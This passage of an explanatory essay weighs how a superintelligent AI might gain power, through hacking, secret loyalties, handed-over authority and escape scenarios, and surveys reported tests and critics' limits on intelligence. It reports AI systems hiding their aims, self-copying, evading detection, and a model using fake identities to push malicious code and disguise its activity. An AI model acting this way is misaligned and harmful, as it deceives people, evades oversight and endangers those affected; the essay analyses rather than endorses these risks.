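Breaking into computer systems could be the fastest option, since software can spread in minutes. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that a cyberweapon requires only a computer, while nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons require a laboratory. An AI could use its access to steal money or run more copies of itself.

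Hacking depends heavily on secrecy, because defenders can fix the weakness or disconnect the machines once they notice an intruder. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a safety team finds that an early model might be able to break into servers, copy itself there and avoid detection, but nobody knows how well it would do over the following weeks. The usefulness of hacking also depends on what people have connected to the network. An AI that took over a hospital's network could cause chaos there, but it could not drive an ambulance with only manual controls.

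Developing new technology would take longer and require far more physical resources and testing. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports critics' warnings that a "wonderweapon" might require a lot of power and many physical experiments, be difficult to fit into existing forces, and then not work properly in the field. According to the essay, the first dangerous inventions would probably be ones that people already foresee, because these are easier to reach, though nobody can list everything a superintelligence might invent. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. More exotic technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, would matter mainly in a fast takeoff, where the leader might be decades ahead of its rivals.

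An AI that wanted to do without people would also need its own industry. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligent AIs have existing factories converted, much as governments converted car factories to make tanks and planes in the Second World War. By the end of 2028, the new factories make a million robots a month, and the robot economy doubles in less than a year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that this is feasible because a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. They add that some plants and insects double in weeks, so later generations of robots might multiply much faster.

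The car factory is a weak guide, though, because it makes cars, not car factories. It relies on mines, steelworks, chip plants and power stations, and an independent robot economy would have to reproduce all of these. No one could hide construction on that scale, but in *AI 2027* no one needs to, because the US and Chinese governments want the factories and investors pay for them.

### Authority that people hand over

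If people put an AI in charge of institutions, robots or weapons, they would give it the means to act in the physical world. How long this took would depend mostly on how quickly governments and companies adopted AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the company that built Agent-5 starts using it internally in November 2027, and December is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5 could attempt an open coup at that point, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it waits while they give it more authority, hiding its aims but doing almost everything else openly.

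Handing authority to AI also removes a human check on power. Tom Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* (2026), that soldiers are obliged to refuse illegal orders and officials can question or delay orders they think are wrong. AI workers designed for complete obedience would not refuse, question or delay orders.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, weapons development and hacking, and it describes three dangers. Leaders could replace their staff with AIs loyal only to them. Someone could give AIs a secret loyalty, which those AIs then build into their successors. And a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

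In the report's hypothetical scenario, the head of a US government AI project makes every new AI system secretly loyal to him. Testing doesn't detect this, and the armed forces install the systems in their drones and tanks. He then surrounds the White House with robots. A plotter might not need most of the army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the armed forces from intervening.

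Davidson and his co-authors write that these dangers carry over largely "like-for-like" to an AI takeover. Secret loyalties carry over most directly, because an AI that designs its successor could make the successor loyal to itself. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 secretly builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Legal authority carries over less well. A president can order the armed forces to adopt a particular system, but an AI would have to persuade someone to give that order.

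A superintelligent AI might gain power by using a human who is plotting a coup. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for a disloyal AI to seize power. Most people would oppose the coup, so the plotter could not ask them to check on the AIs and would have to trust the AIs instead. The plotter could end up as a figurehead without knowing it.

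A successful coup would still give the plotter, or the AI, control of only one country. Davidson suggests that someone who wanted to control the world might start with the country that leads in AI and expand from there, but by then the other nuclear powers would have seen the coup.

### Two scenarios and what they assume

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading US company keeps using Agent-4 even though its researchers have evidence that the AI is working against them. Once the AI has enough robots to do without humans, it kills them all with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, people regain control of the AI, and a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up with power over humanity's future.

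The race ending assumes that a Chinese rival is only two or three months behind, which gives the company and the government a reason not to stop. It also assumes that the Chinese AI, which understands what Agent-5 is doing, makes a deal with it instead of exposing it. If the Chinese AI warned its government, the plan might fail. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company has two strong competitors one month behind, which seemed more realistic at the start of 2026.

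*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a story in which a company called Galvanic trains a reasoning model named Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Sable secretly copies itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and later causes a pandemic that makes people more dependent on AI. It becomes vastly superintelligent only near the end, after it has gained most of its resources, so its rise does not begin with an intelligence explosion.

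The story assumes that one company's model can escape and stay hidden while it gains power. It also gives Sable abilities that leading models lacked when the book came out, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words, which would make its thoughts harder for people to read. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains the changes made for a video version, calls it plausible that models could gain these abilities within a few years.

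The AIs in the two stories succeed for nearly opposite reasons. People trust Agent-5 with more and more authority, so better security at the data centre would hardly have helped. Sable succeeds because nobody knows it has escaped, and refusing to give AI systems authority would not have stopped it from stealing money or hiring people.

### What chess can and can't predict

Someone who rejects both stories might still expect a superintelligence to find another way to gain power, just as one can expect Kasparov to win at chess without knowing what moves he will make. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors also use a chess analogy to explain why they become less certain about their story as its AIs surpass the best humans.

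Chess ratings show how confident such a prediction can be. The Elo rating system turns a difference in rating, d, into the weaker player's expected score, which counts a draw as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The chess program Stockfish 14 has a rating of about 3,550. A casual player rated 1,100 would have an expected score of less than one in a million against it. Adding more human players would not help much. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers a match between the chess program AlphaZero and all the world's grandmasters, who would work together and have a day for each move. The author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before the humans won one.

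Small advantages can add up, so a player who is slightly better at every move of a long game can win nearly all the time. In the parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a club player insists that a rival with three times his experience might be only 10% better at any particular skill, but declines to bet on beating that rival.

The two sides in a struggle for the world would start with unequal forces, and they would also face much more luck and hidden information than chess players do. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argues that under great uncertainty, an advantage in intelligence helps only on average and over a long time, so it might not decide a single struggle for world domination. Even a far more intelligent forecaster could hardly predict the weather on a given day next year. A patient AI could reduce this problem by waiting for good odds or by making many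 small moves whose failure it could survive, but waiting would also give people more time to notice it.

People can know some of a superintelligent AI's limits without knowing its plan. It needs computers and electricity, and it needs either human hands or robots to build anything. Similarly, a chess player facing an opponent they have no hope of beating still knows that the opponent's bishops will stay on squares of their own colour.

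### Too detailed to be likely, too vague to test

Any detailed story of an AI takeover is almost certainly wrong, because each added step makes the whole story less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in the *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they write that their story about an AI called Sable isn't a prediction. But they argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same outcome.

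This reply is correct in principle, but its strength depends on how independent the routes to power are. If an AI has five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 41%. Now suppose that every route requires the AI to hide its aims for a year, which it has a 20% chance of doing, and that each route then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 19%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 20%. Nearly all the routes in this literature require the AI to hide its aims at first, so they are far from independent.

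If an argument leaves out the details and claims only that a superintelligence would find some way to win, no observation made before a superintelligence exists could count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and a fictional story where readers would expect evidence. Lawfare says the book leaves open, among other questions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

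Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a detailed scenario for this reason. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, and they say in *AI 2027* that having to be concrete gave them a much better sense of the strategic situation. Their scenario will not come true exactly as written, but people can check parts of it over time, such as whether governments let AI systems run weapons factories and whether the systems that monitor an AI can detect deception. Evidence on those points would also bear on many other scenarios, because an AI that could not hide its aims would lose most of its routes to power.

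## Which of these abilities have AI systems already shown?

By December 2026, AI systems had broken into a hardened test network, solved a famous problem in mathematics and used fake identities to deceive a stranger. None of these systems was a superintelligence. Their successes are stronger evidence than their failures, because an AI would not need an intelligence explosion to do what they have done, and a superintelligence might succeed where they failed.

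### Breaking into networks

Some of the clearest measurements are of hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI reported that a newer version of the model completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10.

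*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run that finished.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
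| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network by routes its designers had not planned. The attacks were also cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 1,000 such attacks would come to $168,000.

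AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. These safeguards matter a lot for ordinary crime, because most criminals would have to use the public version, which has them on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of ways to get around them. They matter less for a takeover, because an AI that wanted to attack would not refuse to carry out its own plan, and only outside controls such as filters and monitoring could stop it.

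The other conditions limit the result more. Zero Energy had no active defenders who might notice an intruder, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. All twelve runs also took place on this one network, so they don't measure the success rate on others. Even on Zero Energy, twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. It scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%.

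Evasion may matter more in a takeover than in a test, because a single discovery could expose the whole plan. If an AI broke into 100 networks and had an independent 5% chance of being caught in each, it would have less than a 1% chance of escaping notice in all of them.

AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI places a model at that level if it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither criterion requires the model to stay hidden or keep control of a system afterwards.

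### Acting against real people

AI agents have also acted against real people during tests. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

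Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs of a test in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but it used fake identities. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this "a severe form of dishonesty".

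The incident shows that a model may try to manipulate people without having power as a goal, but it is weaker evidence that a model can manipulate them well. The maintainer wasn't fooled, and the agent's use of an anonymity network set off the alarm at AISI. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But the unauthorised activity had begun up to three days earlier, and AISI judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it from succeeding.

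In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out what would have made the model stop. They edited the summary from which it resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

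The researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 did not try, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack more often.

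The differences between models are hard to interpret. In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its results as fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real. The later Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this awareness or better training explains the later models' improvement. If awareness explains it, these models might still attack when they don't suspect a test.

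In other tests, Claude models got into systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it more than six months later. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

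The delay shows that an AI's actions can go unnoticed even when it makes no special effort to hide them. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes these incidents and similar ones at other companies to a lack of monitoring. Better monitoring would make this behaviour harder to repeat, so past delays may overstate how long a future AI could stay hidden.

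### Changing people's minds

Controlled experiments measure persuasion better than a single failed attempt does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade people on 707 political issues, in experiments with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. They measured participants' agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with a control group's.

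The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. A follow-up found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after one month. If the 16-point effect faded at the same rate, about 6 points would remain after a month.

Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. This training made more difference than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual, which is some evidence that greater general ability doesn't automatically make an AI irresistibly persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an AI that relied on them would risk losing people's trust once they checked its claims.

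Effects on voters' views of candidates can be smaller. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Rand and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a model that argued for one of the candidates. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points.

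Shifts of this size could decide a close election if an AI reached enough voters and its opponents lacked an equally persuasive one. But the participants had agreed to the conversations and gave up nothing by changing their answers. An AI seeking power might need an engineer to hand over a password or an officer to disobey an order, and these experiments didn't test whether a model could persuade anyone to do such things. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be more persuasive.

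### Discoveries with strategic value

The strongest results are in research. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A single agent running day and night would need about a century to do that much work.

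The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. If he is right, the agents started with a valuable hint, though they still completed the proof.

The result also shows that thousands of agents can work together on one difficult problem, which is relevant to whether many copies of an AI could compete for power as a single group. These agents shared a goal and used computers that OpenAI provided. A computer could also check their finished proof, but a plan to outwit a government can't be checked that way before someone tries it.

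In AISI's July test, agents also coordinated without being asked to, though on a smaller scale. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. They were all trying to solve the same challenge, so this doesn't show that AIs with different goals would cooperate.

Breaking encryption might give someone power over other people, which solving the Navier–Stokes problem does not. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest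 encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

US agencies gave differing accounts of the danger. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse suddenly.

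Outsiders can't tell how much power such a discovery would bring unless they know which algorithms are affected and how much an attack would cost. The discovery would have to stay secret to keep its full value, because others would change their encryption once they learned of it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new encryption standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

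An AI that found such a weakness by itself and kept it secret could use it for longer. But here the models were working under researchers who learned of the results and reported them. Two companies also made such discoveries separately in recent months, which suggests that a leading AI could not count on being the only one to know about a weakness.

### Shops, robots and factories

There is less evidence that AI can make money independently. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It set prices, chose stock and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. In the first phase, which lasted about a month, the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. Newer models did better in a second phase later that year, but people could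 still lead them into bad deals.

These results are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, for example, while its successor solved it in every completed run. But even running the shop at a profit would be a modest test, because its owners wanted it to succeed and its customers were mostly Anthropic's employees. An AI gathering money for a takeover would have to do business on a much larger scale and hide what the money was for.

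An AI trying to take control of the world would also have to plan over a much longer period than most of these tests lasted. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to break into Zero Energy, and the Navier–Stokes agents needed less than four days. A two-year plan would have to keep working despite staff changes, new security measures and new rival models.

Language models not built for robotics can now do some physical tasks in simulation by controlling a robot. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. At that rate, it would complete a job of five such tasks in a row only about 8% of the time, assuming that the tasks are independent and that it can't retry any of them.

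Robots do better at a narrow job with specialised software. Google DeepMind reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Because the trial used real production lines, it is better evidence about factory work than a simulation is. But packing parts is a small part of making a car, and the trial didn't test whether robots could repair one another, run the line without people or build another factory.

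### From separate abilities to taking control

Bostrom and later writers describe routes an AI could take to power, and AI systems have shown some of the abilities these routes require more clearly than others. AI already speeds up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, though people still direct that work.

| Route to power | Shown so far? | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Largely | Beating active defenders and staying hidden for months |
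| Research | Largely in mathematics, partly elsewhere | Turning a discovery into a weapon or another working technology |
| Coordination | Partly | Holding together when agents have different tasks or owners |
| Persuasion | Partly | Getting people to take risks or break rules |
| Making money | Partly, on a small scale | Building a fortune while hiding its purpose |
| Robots and industry | Partly, for single tasks | Running factories and supply chains without people |
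| Official authority | Not tested | Getting governments to hand over control and keeping it |

Even if AI systems had shown every ability in the table, this would not establish that an AI could take control. Different models produced these results, often with help that a hostile AI might lack. OpenAI provided the computers for the Navier–Stokes proof, and people stocked the shelves in Anthropic's shop. An AI working against its developers would have to earn or steal such help, or trick people into providing it.

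A model that is good at hacking and persuasion could still be bad at a plan that needs both, if using one ability revealed the other.

We also can't estimate an AI's chance of taking over simply by multiplying its success rates from separate tests. Suppose a takeover required six independent steps and the AI had a 90% chance of succeeding at each attempt. Its overall chance would be 53% if it had one try at each step and 94% if it had two. Whether it got a second try would depend on whether people noticed the first failure and how they responded, which tests without active opponents can't measure.

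A more realistic test would give an AI months to work, real money and opponents trying to stop it, but such a test would be hard to contain. Mythos 5 targeted strangers on the internet even though its task was only to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network.

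## What limits how far intelligence turns into power?

An AI could outdo everyone at hacking, science and persuasion and still gain power slowly, or never gain enough to control the world. Critics of the takeover argument point out that most of what people can do depends on their society, that experiments and factories take time however clever their designers are, and that some things are impossible to predict. Most of these objections have good replies, and some of the best come from the critics themselves.

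### One mind and a whole society

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people are powerful largely because they share their discoveries and save them up over generations. Introductions to AI risk often say that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, which she thinks mistakes the source of human power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob also benefits from the banks and communications that let millions of strangers work together.

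Chapman adds in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technology began to make a large difference only a few thousand years ago. That date may be too late, since people with stone tools had reached Australia and the Americas long before. But innate intelligence apparently rose little as humans became more powerful, so accumulated knowledge explains their gain in power better.

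If this is right, an AI as clever as one person but cut off from society could do almost nothing, and an AI twice as clever as anyone else would earn a larger share of the technology that everyone can already buy, not technology twice as good. Even with von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs. Grace concludes that expecting an AI slightly smarter than a person to outdo such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

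She allows for exceptions where success depends on the single best mind. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Then humanity as a whole can't either, so the first AI that can solve a 10 surpasses everyone at once, even if it is only slightly better than the best human.

An intelligence explosion would also produce far more than one mind. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human thinking every year. If the Manhattan Project took 300,000 years of human work (a hundred thousand people for three years), the copies would match that total in about eleven days. This comparison overstates what the AI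 could do, because most of those people were building and running factories, and faster thinking would not have replaced them.

Grace concedes much of this. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's recorded knowledge and at coordinating. If so, her objection may make little difference to the conclusion. She also thinks the outcome probably depends on the total amount of AI thought. Systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Her objection is therefore strongest early in an explosion, when AI systems are few and only a little better than people.

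One limit on an AI's power does not depend on how many copies of it are running. A person's power depends heavily on whether other people employ, pay, listen to or elect them, and people may choose not to do any of this for AI systems. Copying an AI that has no legal rights would not give it any. If a company sells its AI's work, the customers get the results and the company gets the money. The AI gains only what it can slip in along the way, such as an advertisement that sells the product and also slightly helps the AI. To gain more, it would have to steal power or persuade people to hand it over.

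The gap between AI and people may also be smaller than it seems, because people can use AI tools. In Grace's example, an independent AI artist would work much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than one using an image generator in late 2022. People might also prefer such tools to an AI agent whose aims they cannot check. She expects agents to keep an advantage in rapid interaction and fast-changing strategic situations, and a struggle for control could easily involve both. People would also need to be sure that their tools were not helping the AI they were trying to stop.

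### Do clever people run the world?

The most intelligent people are not generally in charge, which suggests that intelligence alone does not bring power. Grace notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but does not bring them close to dominating others. Intelligence does not always bring control between species either, since elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them.

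The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. In his view, Donald Trump is powerful because he gets authority from the US government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate, and training an AI to write better code doesn't give it anything similar.

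The usual reply, as Hastings-Woodhouse gave it, is that differences in intelligence among humans are tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst, while the gap between amateur play and random moves may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. This is decent evidence that an AI might take a while to pass through the human range, but the best chess programs are now rated hundreds of points above any human.

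A better answer is that AIs could act as a group. Patel himself observes that intelligence does far more for nations than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. A reader replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical AI copies could pursue one goal together, and that a single system might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's instincts. If so, the copies would be more like Britain than like Trevithick. Patel expects AI to win power less dramatically, through automated firms that outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means.

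Power also takes forms other than high office. *Three Notions of “Power”* distinguishes dominance, which most people imagine when they think of an AI "taking over", from bargaining power, the ability to get things from others through trade. The founders of Instagram had bargaining power without commanding anyone. The essay suggests that very capable AI systems would rely little on dominance, so an AI could become powerful without looking much like a dictator.

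Grace's broadest objection is that the argument for AI takeover seems to apply equally to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that don't match humanity's, can do things that no individual can, and benefit from gaining power. By the same reasoning, they should end up controlling the future at humanity's expense, yet people mostly keep them in check. Someone might reply that corporations consist of humans, or are not clever or united enough. Grace answers that anyone making the argument about AI must then state these conditions and show that AI would meet them.

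An AI produced by an intelligence explosion would plausibly face fewer limits than a corporation does. Its workers could not resign or talk to a journalist unless they had been built that way, and it could double its staff by copying them. The comparison with corporations is also less reassuring because the East India Company had conquered much of India by the early nineteenth century, with a private army larger than Britain's own. The British government took away the company's powers in 1858, but the company had always depended on British law and British officers, and an AI might not depend on a government in that way.

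### Where being cleverer hardly helps

An AI can vastly outperform people at a task only if there is room for improvement. There is none in tic-tac-toe, which any careful adult can play perfectly. Grace adds that in some other tasks, people already get most of the value. A fork is perhaps 95% as good as a fork can be, so even a brilliant fork designer would not change much.

Contests are harder to classify. A superhuman prosecutor would beat a human defence lawyer, but might have no advantage over a superhuman one. Much better advertisements might soon lose their advantage as people become much better at resisting them. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room above human performance overall, particularly where people think slowly or use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators.

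Other tasks leave little room because they are too hard for anyone. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, examine chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, then after t days it has grown to

initial error × 2^(t/d)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown 1,000-fold. The forecast then lasts about ten days, which is about how long real weather simulations stay useful. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to 20 days, and instruments a million times more precise to only 30. No amount of intelligence can remove the uncertainty completely, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure the starting point.

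Chaos might also protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. If it makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle, even a superintelligence could not predict exactly how a person would respond to everything it said, so precise long-term control would be harder.

Readers of the essay replied that an agent doesn't need to predict everything. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they can build roofs that keep them dry whenever it rains. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it in the parts of the table where the flippers can reach it. An AI could also choose plans that work whatever happens, or adjust them as it goes. One reader argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, since a tiny push can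 have large effects. Another answered that such steering requires constant attention, and that opponents who react quickly need much less intelligence to cancel the pushes. Chaos is therefore a much smaller obstacle to an AI that can keep intervening than to a takeover plan fixed years in advance. But each intervention would give people another chance to notice it.

### Waiting for the physical world

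Amodei argues that intelligence is only one of the things a project needs. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five factors that could hold back even a country of geniuses:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and machines run at their own pace
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and few results to choose between them
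- complexity, including chaos
- constraints from humans, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits
- the laws of physics.

The first of these can matter even when it affects only a small part of a project. A project might take nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for cells to grow. Thinking a hundred times as fast would cut the nine months to less than three days, but the project would still take about 33 days, making it only about nine times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the month of waiting would limit the speedup to ten times.

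Benthall explains more precisely why a shortage of data is hard to think one's way around. He treats a predicting agent as one that uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of a hypothesis H, given data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Such an agent can get better in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until it makes no errors. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start with better prior beliefs, P(H), but it has no intelligent way to improve these without learning something from outside. And it can get better data, which has no fixed limit but requires interacting with the world. If two theories start out equally likely and fit all the existing data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves them equally likely, however powerful the computer. Benthall acknowledges that his argument is not decisive. Real systems are also far from perfect reasoning, so they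 could learn much more from the data people already have.

Amodei thinks that someone clever enough could make many discoveries in biology by seeing connections others have missed, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold or more. The gene-editing technique CRISPR, for example, is based on a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes in general. Amodei also expects intelligence to get around other limits over time. An AI might, for instance, invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

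Some readers of *Machines of Loving Grace* thought even this was too cautious. One asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided. Another suggested that an AI using human-like robots could run experiments at least ten times as fast as one working through people, though someone would first have to build the robots.

A hostile AI would also escape some of the delays Amodei describes. A new medicine needs years of trials because it has to be safe, but a weapon wouldn't need safety trials. Amodei says that an AI with good aims would respect the law, and a hostile one might not. But it would have to avoid attracting attention, which might slow it down more than regulations do. Delays matter most to an AI with a short lead. If its new weapon needs a year of tests and its rivals are three months behind, they could have similar systems long before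 the weapon is ready.

### Would skill at AI research carry over?

An intelligence explosion would start with AI systems that are very good at AI research. Most accounts assume that these systems, or their successors, would soon be very good at everything else. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that they would not, because getting good at most things takes practice, and an AI in a data centre can practise only a few of them.

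Reed points out that models have developed very unevenly, and could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still losing at tic-tac-toe. Companies have been improving their models partly by building practice environments one at a time. One supplier says each takes an engineer a week and targets a single observed weakness. Progress of this kind doesn't look like a general ability rising in every area at once.

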